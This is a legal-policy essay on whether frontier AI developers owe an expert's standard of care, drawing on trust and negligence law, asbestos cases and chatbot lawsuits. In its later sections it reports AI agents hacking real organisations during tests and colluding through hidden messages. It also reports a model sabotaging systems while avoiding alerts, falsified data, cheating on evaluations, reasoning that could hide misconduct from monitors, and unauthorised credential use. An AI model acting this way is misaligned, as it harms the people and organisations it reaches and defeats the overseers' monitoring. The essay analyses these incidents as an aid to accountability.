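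The manufacturers had plenty of warning. By the mid-1930s, doctors accepted that asbestos dust caused lung disease. A 1945 study of insulation workers in navy shipyards found only three cases of asbestosis and called the work relatively safe, but 95 per cent of the men had worked in the trade for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes ten to 25 years or longer to appear. A study of 1,522 insulation workers published in 1965 found signs of the disease in almost half. During Borel's career, no manufacturer warned the workers or tested how its products affected them.

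The jury found four of the six remaining manufacturers negligent, but it also found that Borel had been careless himself, and his widow won on the basis of strict liability. Judge John Minor Wisdom, upholding the verdict, wrote that a manufacturer must have "the knowledge and skill of an expert". He drew several consequences from this:

- A manufacturer must keep up with scientific research, and the court will presume that it knows what the research has found.
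- It must test its product, and the amount of testing must match the danger.
- It may not simply wait for other people to raise the alarm.

This rule is closer to the one for American pension managers than to the special-skills rule, because a manufacturer that knows nothing about its product's dangers still has to meet an expert's standard. An AI developer that never looked for dangerous abilities in its model would breach the rule, and one that ran the wrong test might too. A developer that checks only single answers could miss a harm that develops over months of conversation, just as the 1945 researchers missed a disease that takes decades to develop.

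*Borel* is of limited help to someone injured by AI. Judge Wisdom was deciding whether manufacturers should have warned the people who handled their products, so that those people could choose whether to take the risk. A warning on the developer's website would not have helped the hospital patient. The expert rule is also part of product liability law, and it is unclear whether software is a product. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, most of the few courts that had considered the question by 2024 thought it was not, unless it was part of a physical object.

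A manufacturer may also escape liability if no expert could have discovered the danger in time. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), another asbestos case, the California Supreme Court allowed companies to present evidence that the science of the day had not revealed the risk. It held that, even under strict liability, a company is liable for failing to warn only if it knew or should have known of the risk. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the company would become the "virtual insurer" of its product. A developer could make the same argument about an ability that appeared unexpectedly in its model, but it would have to explain why a careful expert could not have found it.

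### Comparing the clauses

The American Law Institute states the negligence rules in its Restatements of Torts, which are separate from its Restatements of Trusts. Section 289(b) of the Restatement (Second), from 1965, contains the superior knowledge rule, and section 299A contains a version of the profession or trade principle. Section 12 of the Restatement (Third), published in 2010, restates the superior knowledge rule more simply.

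| Rule | Skill or knowledge that counts | Effect of claiming skill | People it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special-skills rule | The trustee's own special skills | A trustee chosen because of the claim must show the skill claimed | Beneficiaries |
| Section 289(b) | The person's own attention, perception, memory, knowledge, intelligence and judgment, where these are above the minimum | None | Anyone whose interests the conduct puts at risk |
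| Section 299A | What members of the profession or trade in good standing normally have | Can raise or lower the level | Mainly the people served, but in Wisconsin also strangers |
| Section 12 | The person's own skills or knowledge, where these exceed most people's | Not mentioned | Anyone the conduct puts at risk |
| Expert-manufacturer rule | What an expert on the product would know | None needed | Users and consumers |

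Like England's Trustee Act, section 289(b) concerns knowledge as well as skill, so it could cover what a developer learns from a worrying test result, a series of complaints or an employee's warning. But it applies only to recognising a risk, not to how expertly a person must then reduce it. Section 12 covers both because it applies to the whole question of whether someone acted with reasonable care.

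Most American trust statutes would require the aunt who was a credit analyst to use her training as trustee. Section 12 is less strict and treats special knowledge as one of the "circumstances to be taken into account". A jury could accept that a developer knew about a danger and still decide that it acted reasonably, for instance because the safeguard would have disabled a feature that hospitals depended on. A trustee can make a similar argument, but he has to show that he used his skill in reaching the decision.

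Claims to expertise matter less in negligence than in trust law. The neighbour who lied about having been a credit analyst would owe nothing extra under section 289(b), which depends on the abilities a person really has. Section 299A would apply to him if he sold his services as an analyst. It requires the normal skill of the trade "unless he represents that he has greater or less skill or knowledge". As with Louisiana's trust statute, its wording does not require anyone to have chosen him because of the claim. A developer that advertised unrivalled expertise in safety could therefore owe its users more than the industry norm.

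The special-skills rule has no equivalent of the words "or less", although a settlor can lower a trustee's duty in other ways. A developer that labelled its model an experimental preview might rely on those words. That seems fair to a customer who read the label and used the model anyway. But it would be odd for the label to reduce the developer's duty to the hospital patient, who never saw it, and courts have good reason not to read the section that way.

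In negligence, public statements about danger are evidence of what a company could foresee. Courts usually excuse a manufacturer when a third party misuses its product in an unforeseeable way. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that many AI researchers have warned about serious misuse and that many frontier companies acknowledge the possibility, which makes it harder for a developer to claim that misuse was unforeseeable. Even so, they expect states to differ. Courts in some states have protected gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society or hard to administer.

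In one respect, negligence law protects people better than trust law does. If a trust deed excludes a bank's duty of skill as trustee, the exclusion binds the children who are the trust's beneficiaries, but an AI developer's terms of service don't bind a hospital patient who never agreed to them.

### A professional standard

Courts usually hold doctors and lawyers to a professional standard of care, also called customary care. The jury decides whether the defendant followed the profession's accepted practice, and expert witnesses explain what that practice is.

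Sharma, in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), proposes applying this standard to the engineers who build AI. Only licensed engineers could work on commercial AI products. They would have to complete standard training, prove their competence, and follow technical and ethical codes, and those who fell short could lose their licence or face a malpractice suit. One of her examples is the Covid-19 pandemic, when companies and researchers rushed out hundreds of AI tools for hospitals. A review of 62 models that read chest images found none fit for use with patients.

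Sharma's plan would cover people in the patient's position. Courts once allowed only clients to sue a professional, but they gradually allowed suits by other people whom the professional's mistakes could foreseeably harm. She adds that a professional can't use a contract to disclaim malpractice liability to those people. She also suggests making one person answerable for each product. In 1981 a walkway collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. The engineer whose seal was on the design argued that others were responsible for their own parts of the work, but a committee of his professional association held him responsible for all of it. The engineer who gives final approval to an AI product would likewise be responsible for all the work on it, from the choice of data to the safety tests.

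Sharma also thinks a licence would help engineers resist their employers. If the profession decided that nobody should publish the weights of highly capable models, for example, Meta could not order its engineers to do so. Trust law offers little help here, because the special-skills rule binds a bank that acts as trustee but does not give its research analysts a reason to refuse an instruction.

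Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, is less ready to treat AI developers as professionals. He thinks the professional standard suits work that is essential to society and carries severe risks, where the law can't define a single duty of care. Medicine and law fit this description, and he thinks ordinary software does too. He did not think AI had become essential, so society would lose less if liability discouraged some of it. He therefore recommends strict liability for now. As AI becomes part of ordinary life, he thinks courts should apply the professional standard to decisions on which experts disagree and engineers must use their judgment, and ordinary reasonable care where experts agree.

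In 2020 Choi argued for treating software developers as professionals, and Sharma criticises him for not extending the idea to AI. He hesitated because AI was a young field without agreed standards. She sees both as reasons to create a profession, since licensing bodies would push engineers to settle on standards. The history of medicine gives her some support. In the middle of the nineteenth century, American medical schools handed out degrees freely, and perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write. Stricter schools, licences and professional associations followed a wave of malpractice suits. But these changes took many decades, and AI companies release new models every few months.

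### Why the professional standard can be more lenient

Suppose five companies each spend two weeks testing a new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks. An independent expert testifies that four more weeks of testing, at little cost, would have exposed the technique that a criminal used against a hospital. Under ordinary negligence, a jury may find all five companies careless, but under a customary-care standard, a developer wins if two weeks is accepted practice.

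In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand gave the classic reason for not letting an industry set its own standard of care. The tugs in the case had no working radios, so their crews missed the weather reports and lost their barges in a storm. Tug owners did not generally supply radios, but Hand held these owners liable anyway, because a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

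Sharma sees deference to experts as an advantage. In the past, juries in medical cases sometimes ignored even unanimous expert testimony, and she expects them to be just as hard on AI engineers once the public's enthusiasm fades. Customary care also protects people who hold a respectable minority view. She imagines an engineer who believes AI systems should only quote their sources word for word. Most of the field would disagree, but building such a system would not be malpractice.

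Deferring to custom is riskier for frontier AI than for medicine. Medical practice develops among many doctors and hospitals, most of which gain nothing if the profession as a whole sets a low standard. The custom in frontier AI would come from a few competing companies, which all save money if none of them tests for longer than two weeks. Sharma would answer that an independent profession should write the standards, but its most knowledgeable members would still be employees of those companies, at least at first.

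The professional standard is stricter in some respects. Choi notes that negligence law usually refuses compensation for purely financial losses but makes an exception for professional malpractice. A business that lost money because a model gave it bad financial advice might therefore have a better chance of compensation if the law treated the engineers as professionals. A developer that fell below its rivals' usual practice would also struggle to meet the standard.

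Much depends on what a state means by a professional standard. Wisconsin compares a doctor or chiropractor with a reasonable member of the profession, which leaves room to argue that the usual practice is unreasonable. The comment in the Uniform Prudent Investor Act that compares professional trustees with "prudent professionals" allows the same argument, so a bank trustee that copied other banks' careless habits could still be liable.

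### Choi's reasonable AI modeler

*Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi 2024) describes what ordinary negligence law would require of people who build AI models. Hobbyists and paid experts alike would have to know what a reasonably prudent AI modeler knows, which might be the equivalent of a doctorate in machine learning. Someone who cleans the training data might have to meet only the standard of a high-school or college graduate. Modelers could not excuse themselves by showing that they didn't know a common technique or that the whole industry neglected a precaution. But they would not have to adopt cutting-edge research, especially if it was not yet established in practice.

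This account describes the minimum well, but it is incomplete for frontier developers because they do much of the cutting-edge research themselves. Choi illustrates his objective standard with drivers, whom the law judges alike whether they race professionally or have just passed their test. But under the superior knowledge rule, a racing driver who sees how to avoid a crash that a beginner could not avoid must use that ability. Similarly, a developer that has discovered a new way to remove a model's safeguards must take it into account. The reasonable modeler of Choi's essay might not have heard of the technique, but a jury could still ask what the company did with its discovery.

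In his article, Choi recommends strict liability for the near term, but in his essay he writes that fault should be the default. The two positions can be reconciled, because he accepts in the essay that strict liability remains the better policy for people who think AI is not ready for public release.

Choi also considers a duty of "utmost care", like the one that innkeepers and railways traditionally owe their customers. This would be the closest match in negligence law to a separate, stricter duty. He is sceptical, because many courts doubt that jurors can tell one degree of care from another. He argues that if people can't agree on what reasonable care means for AI, they will find it no easier to agree on a higher standard. Such a duty might turn into strict liability without anyone having chosen it.

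Published safety standards could give the jury a firmer basis for its decision, though probably not a final answer. In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) surveyed how American courts have used standards in technology cases, from railways to digital platforms. Courts almost never treated compliance as conclusive proof of care, and they rarely treated a failure to comply as enough on its own to prove carelessness. The survey covers a fairly small set of reported decisions, and Hurwitz and Lu acknowledge that they researched and drafted the article with ChatGPT's help, so it is better evidence of a general pattern than of exact frequencies. The pattern suggests that a developer could not defend itself simply by showing that it followed an industry code. AI standards are also weaker because the people writing them have had few accidents to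 learn from.

### Ramakrishnan's defence of ordinary negligence

Most legal scholars who write about AI have looked for something stricter than negligence, or at least different. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that negligence should remain the foundation, with some changes, mainly because it covers more cases. A developer can cause harm without selling anything, for example if a model escapes during internal use, thieves steal its weights, or the company publishes the weights for anyone to download. Product liability will be hard to apply to such cases, but the duty to take reasonable care applies to all of them.

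Ramakrishnan also objects to making product liability the main rule. Product liability focuses on the finished product, but the fault may lie in how a company ran its tests. It also focuses on what consumers expect, but the victim may be a bystander. He prefers negligence to strict liability because a jury applying negligence can consider the benefits a model brings to people who never pay the developer. A company that had to pay for every harm but received only part of the benefit might withhold useful abilities.

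He argues mostly from the consequences for society. He thinks justice between the injured person and the developer is central to tort law, but he finds both the law and ordinary moral thinking divided on whether that justice favours negligence or strict liability. So one can accept his defence of negligence liability and still think a developer has a stricter moral duty than the law enforces.

Ramakrishnan admits that existing negligence law leaves some victims without a remedy, which he calls the "remedial black-hole problem". Suppose a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, or its chatbot has sexual conversations with a child who suffers severe distress. Negligence law would usually not help either victim, because neither has a physical injury. Ramakrishnan proposes requiring developers to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional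 wrongs if a person did them.

Ramakrishnan also wants to make it easier to prove carelessness. Suppose a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide. The parents would usually have to show what the company did wrong in training or testing the model, which requires expert witnesses and a long search through the company's records. Ramakrishnan would let the jury infer carelessness from the chatbot's behaviour alone. In a stronger version of the proposal, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

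Neither change would raise the standard of care, but the second could do more for victims than a stricter standard. The child's parents lack evidence of what the developer did, much as Miss Nestle lacked evidence of her loss. Ramakrishnan's rule would fill that gap, but the parents would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the death.

### The lawsuits

The first important ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation with chatbots on Character.AI, an app in which users talk to fictional characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims and allowed her to treat the app as a product in her claims about its design. At that stage the judge had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true, so the order did not decide whether the company had been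 careless. It also did not hold the company to an expert's standard. Ramakrishnan takes the ruling as some evidence that victims of very bad chatbot behaviour will be able to reach a jury.

No jury heard the *Garcia* case. In January 2026 Bloomberg Law reported that Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, had agreed to settle it along with four related cases. Settlements set no precedent. Van der Merwe and colleagues had warned in 2024 that they would slow the development of the law, because most viable claims settle and judges can make new law only in cases that reach them.

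The other suits are still mostly allegations. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself and that OpenAI's software had flagged hundreds of his messages about self-harm. Plaintiffs filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California on a single day that November. In December a bank sued on behalf of the estate of a woman whose son had killed her, alleging that ChatGPT had confirmed his delusion that she was plotting against him. In *Doe v. OpenAI*, from April 2026, the plaintiff alleges that the company's system had flagged the user. Florida filed its own suit in June 2026.

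The December case most resembles the hospital patient's, because the person who died was not the one using the model. The allegations about flags test the superior knowledge rule most directly. If they are true, the developer had information about a particular person that nobody else had, and jurors would ask what a reasonable company would have done with that information.

OpenAI could reply that a flag is not knowledge, since software produces many false alarms and perhaps no employee saw this one. Suppose a company's software flags 100,000 conversations a week, of which 2,000 are real emergencies. If paying a person to check each one costs $5, checking them all costs $500,000 a week, or $250 for every real emergency found. On those figures Learned Hand's test would require the company to check, because $250 is tiny compared with the value of a chance to save a life. The answer could change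 if reviewers could not recognise an emergency from the text, or could not help once they had. Users may also object to strangers reading their conversations.

Blaming the model is a weak defence for developers. Choi thinks a company that releases an unpredictable system without proper controls is still responsible if it could have foreseen the general kind of harm. A California statute passed in 2025 bars defendants from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. Companies may also rely on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. Choi reports substantial doubt that it applies, because the model generates the words itself.

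Ramakrishnan wrote that, as of 2026, ordinary negligence was the only tort liability that clearly applied to AI developers. So a court had probably not adopted an expert standard by then, although a trial judge in one of the California cases could have discussed one in an unpublished order. For now, a plaintiff who wants a jury to count a developer's expertise against it has to argue from cases about other industries, such as trucking and asbestos.

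## Do developers know more about their models' dangers than anyone else?

The superior knowledge rule helps a plaintiff only if the developer really does know more than other people. Frontier developers certainly hold information about their models that nobody else has. But in July 2026 the victim of an attack by OpenAI's agents reported it before OpenAI had traced it to them. Both OpenAI and Anthropic also admit that their tests can miss dangerous behaviour. The answer depends on which kind of expertise one means:

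- Private facts are what a company learns from its own tests, logs and unreleased models.
- Skill in building models is the ability to train a capable model and change how it behaves.
- Skill in managing catastrophic risk is the ability to foresee rare disasters and prevent them, which people who run nuclear plants also need.
- Represented skill is what the company tells the public it can do.

The aunt who was once a credit analyst could interpret a company's accounts but saw only what the company published. A frontier developer can be in the opposite position, with a huge number of private records but limited ability to interpret them.

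### What only the developer can see

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, includes a test that no outsider could have run. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. At that level, a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

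OpenAI had Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, each redo the last step of 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. Software imitated the surrounding systems, and an automated monitor graded any misconduct. Astra received 34 flags for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking, and Sol received 73. In one of Astra's cases, a user had asked for help with duplicate notifications, and the model used a secret credential to read Slack messages without permission.

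OpenAI also rebuilt some of its internal systems and instructed Astra to sabotage them unnoticed. Astra sometimes avoided setting off the alert that calls in the security team. A university researcher could invent a similar test but wouldn't know how OpenAI's alerts work.

Anthropic holds similar information. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers unreleased models, and its headings identify one model only as "Model 2". Anthropic redacted the public version. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports, based partly on internal measures of the company's own work, that AI has not produced a sustained doubling in its pace of development.

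*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that this opacity makes companies' safety claims hard to verify. The companies check the claims themselves or hire evaluators to test the finished product. Developers therefore know far more than everyone else about the facts they keep private. These include the facts the hospital patient's family would most want, such as what the developer's tests showed about the model's ability to break into computers.

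### Records that nobody had understood in time

A developer can have a record of what its models did without knowing what they did. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August.

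METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, later reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. So the evidence existed, but for several days the victim knew more about the attack than OpenAI did. Under the superior knowledge rule, OpenAI could argue that it didn't yet know. That argument would be weaker under the expert-manufacturer rule, which also counts what a competent expert would have found out.

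On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Harmful software from one of the models ran on 15 systems, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Those dates don't show when Anthropic found out. It may have known for months before telling the public, or it may have overlooked the evidence in its own records until late.

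Anthropic's published risk ratings suggest that the breaches changed its view of its models' risk. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, reported that the company had rated a more capable model, Fable 5, as posing "very low" alignment risk, meaning the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions. The company found no new concerns in Opus 5. Six days later, it disclosed breaches that had begun in the spring. By September the rating was "low", a change Anthropic attributed to increased uncertainty after the disclosures about cybersecurity tests.

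### What outsiders found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Astra in difficult simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be on by accident, though no real system was within reach. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked software projects that were not part of the exercise. When AISI ruled out internet use more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs.

AISI also compared the two models. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off, and Sol did so in 6.3 per cent. OpenAI's headline finding was that Astra stays within its limits better than Sol. Both results can be right, because OpenAI's figure comes from tens of thousands of ordinary coding tasks, while AISI tested hard hacking problems where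 earlier attempts had failed. An average over ordinary tasks doesn't show how a model behaves in a rare situation, which could matter far more to a hospital.

One weakness of AISI's results is that Astra's written reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected its behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had the same problem. Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one test, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol, but its reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence either way.

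In June, METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, which it defined as raising the score by exploiting bugs or using forbidden strategies. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In September, METR (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic.

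All of these findings depended on access that the developers had granted, usually for a short time.

| Evaluator and model | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | The final model, a "railfree" version and the raw reasoning | Confidentiality agreement; OpenAI had to approve the published text |
| METR, Claude Opus 5.5 | Ten business days, with five tasks | Anthropic could review and edit the text; METR did not check the company's own risk thresholds |
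| Apollo Research, GPT-6 Astra | Three days, two of them with visible reasoning | No access to Sol's reasoning for comparison |
| AISI, GPT-6 Astra | Simulated exercises | A narrow range of misconduct |

Anthropic says external testing is consistent with its view that Opus 5.5 has not sharply accelerated the company's research. METR, which ran tests on that question, said it was not trying to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR's tests can therefore support Anthropic's judgment, but they are not an audit of it.

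Outsiders can therefore discover dangers that a developer's own tests miss or obscure by averaging results. They seem to do best when they ask a different question from the developer's, and they still need the developer to give them access.

### Building a model without understanding it

Few organisations can train a model like Astra. Their engineers learn things from doing so that outsiders can't easily learn, such as how a model's behaviour changes during training. But they may be able to produce or measure a behaviour without being able to explain it.

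Models like Astra write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI uses automated monitors to search that reasoning, known as the chain of thought, for signs of misconduct. A model that can easily shape its reasoning on request might also be able to hide something there. OpenAI tests for this by giving the model a problem and an instruction about its reasoning, such as to write it entirely in lower case. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words), Astra followed the instruction 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5.

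OpenAI is still investigating why. It found that the ability grew during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. It is fairly confident that it didn't put significant pressure on the reasoning by grading it directly, and quite confident that the model's architecture isn't responsible. Only OpenAI could have ruled out those explanations, because only it has the training records, but it still doesn't know the cause. It warns that if future models continue the trend, it would probably soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misconduct.

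Anthropic admits to comparable limits. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges current tests can't identify every possible failure before release. The August risk report has headings for several ways its conclusions could be wrong. Models might have "stronger covert capabilities than we believe", their abilities might change suddenly as they grow, and they might recognise tests more often than the company thinks.

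Measurement is becoming harder for developers and outside evaluators alike. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic's autonomy tests are "fully saturated", meaning that models score too high for the tests to separate them, and that the company is "going on vibes". That is an unfriendly description of expert judgment, but relying on judgment is a real weakness because outsiders can't check it as they could check a score. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure with its own tests.

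Frontier developers are much better at building models than almost everyone else, though the differences among them are presumably much smaller. They are only modestly better than outsiders at predicting what a new model will do in an unfamiliar situation, and they often don't know enough to be confident. Under a standard of care, a jury could hardly blame a company for failing to predict what no expert could, but a company that knows its predictions are poor has a reason to be more careful.

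### Managing catastrophic risk

The Hugging Face attack suggests that a company can be very good at training models without being especially good at preventing disasters. OpenAI concluded from tests it ran afterwards that the safeguards on its commercial products at the time would have prevented the attack. If that is right, the company already had the tools to stop it but had not applied them where the agents were running. The special-skills rule treats this kind of failure to use a skill as a breach by a trustee. Barclays' trust company similarly failed to get regular reports from the property company, which it could have had just by asking.

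After the attack, OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing to deal with weaknesses that it says the incident "brought to light". The company had therefore not found those weaknesses by itself.

Other industries have managed catastrophic risk for much longer than AI developers have. Kierans and colleagues compare AI development with nuclear energy, aviation software, healthcare and cybersecurity. A standard for aviation software requires developers to document their work throughout a program's life so that regulators can audit it. But expertise may not be enough. Japan's nuclear industry had plenty of technical knowledge before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, but research that Kierans and colleagues cite found that its governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Important safety problems continued while everyone followed the formal procedures.

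Some of the relevant knowledge is about the danger rather than about AI. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones, because it shares weaknesses with an earlier model that limit its ability to replace scarce human experts. Judging how well a model can replace those experts requires knowing what weapons makers find difficult, and governments probably know more about this than an AI company does.

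Developers have an advantage in AI-specific safeguards. OpenAI raised its models' success rate in resisting one set of hidden malicious instructions from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent, and a nuclear industry veteran would not know how to do that. But developers have no clear lead over outsiders in managing catastrophic risk as a whole, and they are probably behind in some parts.

### Claims to expertise

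Trust law can hold a trustee to the skill it claimed, so it matters what developers claim. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), dated 3 September, describes Astra as "better aligned" than Sol and "significantly more robust than its predecessors". It also refers to the company's "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing", meaning tests of whether people can trick the model into giving forbidden help. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), dated 22 September, reports that the model achieved the best scores of any model to date on the company's automated audit of behaviour, which Anthropic calls the most comprehensive alignment test it runs.

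These are mostly claims about the models. Anthropic calls Opus 5.5 "the new leading model", but that claim is about performance. Anthropic's statement about "any model to date" is the closest either announcement comes to claiming a lead over rivals on safety, and it is based on Anthropic's own test. But a company that advertises the results of its safety tests also implies that it knows how to run them. That might be enough under a rule like Louisiana's, which doesn't require anyone to have relied on the claim. The uniform acts do require reliance, and few customers read a safety overview before subscribing.

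Both companies also publish bad news about their models, which makes their claims harder to dismiss as boasts. OpenAI warns in its overview that Astra's misconduct is harder to monitor than Sol's. Anyone who read that warning could not say that OpenAI had promised it could always monitor Astra's behaviour.

The claims have still sometimes been stronger than the evidence supported. On 9 September, six days after Astra's release, OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, making clear that seeing no failures in them doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The system card's opening summary now mentions limitations caused by the model's awareness of being tested, but the separate overview dated 3 September does not. Someone who read only the overview would have had a more favourable picture than someone who read the revised card.

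Represented skill is therefore the easiest kind to prove, since the companies date and publish their claims. Comparing a claim with the company's actual skill is harder, because the records that would show the difference are private and belong to the company.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed, among other things, that developers embed third-party evaluators inside their companies. Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for others. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Altman pledged OpenAI would match the commitment.

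Embedded evaluators would do the most to narrow the gap between the private facts developers know and what outsiders know. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes analysing a developer's internal incidents, including whether training might suppress evidence of worse misconduct, and assessing whether the company's own agents could do serious harm without being caught. Evaluators can't answer those questions with ten days of access to a finished model, but they might with access to the logs and the people who run the monitors.

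An embedded evaluator might not have caught the Hugging Face attack in time. Nobody can read 70,000 messages as they arrive, so the evaluator would have depended on automated monitors, perhaps the company's own. Those monitors would have helped only if someone had applied them to the test in question.

The public also doesn't necessarily learn what evaluators know. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on Sol, and Anthropic could edit the summary of METR's tests on Opus 5.5. If embedded evaluators work under similar terms, a few more people will understand the dangers, but the hospital patient's family may learn little. An evaluator who could publish without the company's approval would help the family much more, though the company could fairly insist on withholding some details, such as instructions that would help criminals.

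The pledge would do less to build evaluators' skill. They would learn less from watching engineers train a model than from training one themselves, and would often have to rely on the engineers to explain their work. If evaluators could ask for extra experiments, such as repeating part of a training run with one thing changed, they could test those explanations.

Outside evaluators could know more than developers about managing catastrophic risk, depending on whom the companies let in. Specialists in measuring AI would mostly add to skills the developers already have, but someone who had investigated air crashes or inspected reactors would bring experience the developers probably lack.

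Embedded evaluators could also check a company's claims against its records before publication. If one had been working at Anthropic in July, with access to the records of the tests that went wrong, the company might have had to defend its "very low" rating before publishing it.

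## What would a prudent expert developer have to do?

A prudent expert developer would have to take what it knows into account before going ahead, investigate warning signs, bring in skills it lacks, monitor a model after release, warn people at risk, and hold the model back if no precaution is good enough. This list is inferred from what the law requires of trustees. No court has drawn it up for AI companies, and the comparison with trustees works better for some steps than for others.

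| Step for the developer | Counterpart in trust law |
|---|---|
| Use its best knowledge in the decision | A trustee with special skills must use them |
| Investigate warning signs | Barclays' trust company should have asked for regular reports from the company it controlled |
| Get outside skill where its own is lacking | A trustee must seek advice on matters it does not understand |
| Monitor after release | A trustee must keep reviewing what it holds, as the bank in *Janes* failed to do |
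| Warn others | A trustee must tell beneficiaries what they need to know to protect themselves |
| Decline to proceed | A trustee must refuse an investment whose risk does not suit the trust |

### Using what the company knows

The bank in *Janes* lost partly because it neglected its own rule about large holdings. A developer makes the same mistake if its safety staff find a danger and the people who decide on the release never hear of it, or overrule the staff without weighing what they found. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI* make a similar but unproven allegation. According to Ramakrishnan, their complaint claims that OpenAI's chief executive moved the launch of the GPT-4o model to 13 May 2024 to beat Google by a day, cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week, and personally overruled staff who wanted more time.

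If they are true, the company's expertise would count heavily against it, because it would have overruled its own safety staff. A developer may still disagree with its experts. A trustee who hears advice and rejects it for good reasons has used its skill, but one who rejected it to get ahead of a rival would struggle to show that it had done so.

A developer's most important decision may come long before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test, and Kierans and colleagues worry that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, where regulators can't see them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees, and use by outsiders, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Anthropic's August risk report also describes a review before internal use.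 A duty that applied only on launch day would miss most of these earlier risks and decisions.

How much care the company owes depends on what its tests show. Ramakrishnan compares three models: one that can carry out a long attack on critical infrastructure by itself, one that can find flaws in sophisticated code, and one that can find flaws only in simple code. The more capable the model, the more caution it calls for, and the better the reason needed to release it. A company that misjudges which of the three it has built will probably choose the wrong safeguards.

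### What the knowledge is worth

Ramakrishnan gives figures in a footnote that show how much can depend on a company's knowledge, although he uses them to discuss companies that could not pay for a disaster. In his example, a developer's model has a 2 per cent chance of causing $200 billion of harm without special safeguards. The developer can choose a basic safety regime costing $10 million, which cuts the probability to 1 per cent, an advanced one costing $50 million, which cuts it to 0.5 per cent, or a comprehensive one costing $200 million, which cuts it to 0.1 per cent.

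Learned Hand's test should compare each regime with the next cheaper one. Moving from the basic to the advanced regime, for example, costs another $40 million and reduces risk by half a percentage point, which is worth $1 billion.

| Regime | Extra cost | Extra loss prevented if the risk starts at 2% | Extra loss prevented if it starts at 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | $2 billion | $20 million |
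| Advanced | $40 million | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Comprehensive | $150 million | $0.8 billion | $8 million |

An expert who knows the 2 per cent figure should pay for all three steps, because each prevents far more loss than it costs. The last column shows a variation that Ramakrishnan does not consider, in which an ordinary manager who has never seen the test results reasonably believes that every one of these risks is a hundred times lower. Under the same test, only the basic regime then prevents more loss than it costs. The manager has therefore been careful after spending $10 million, but an expert who stops there has left out $190 million of safeguards that reasonable care required.

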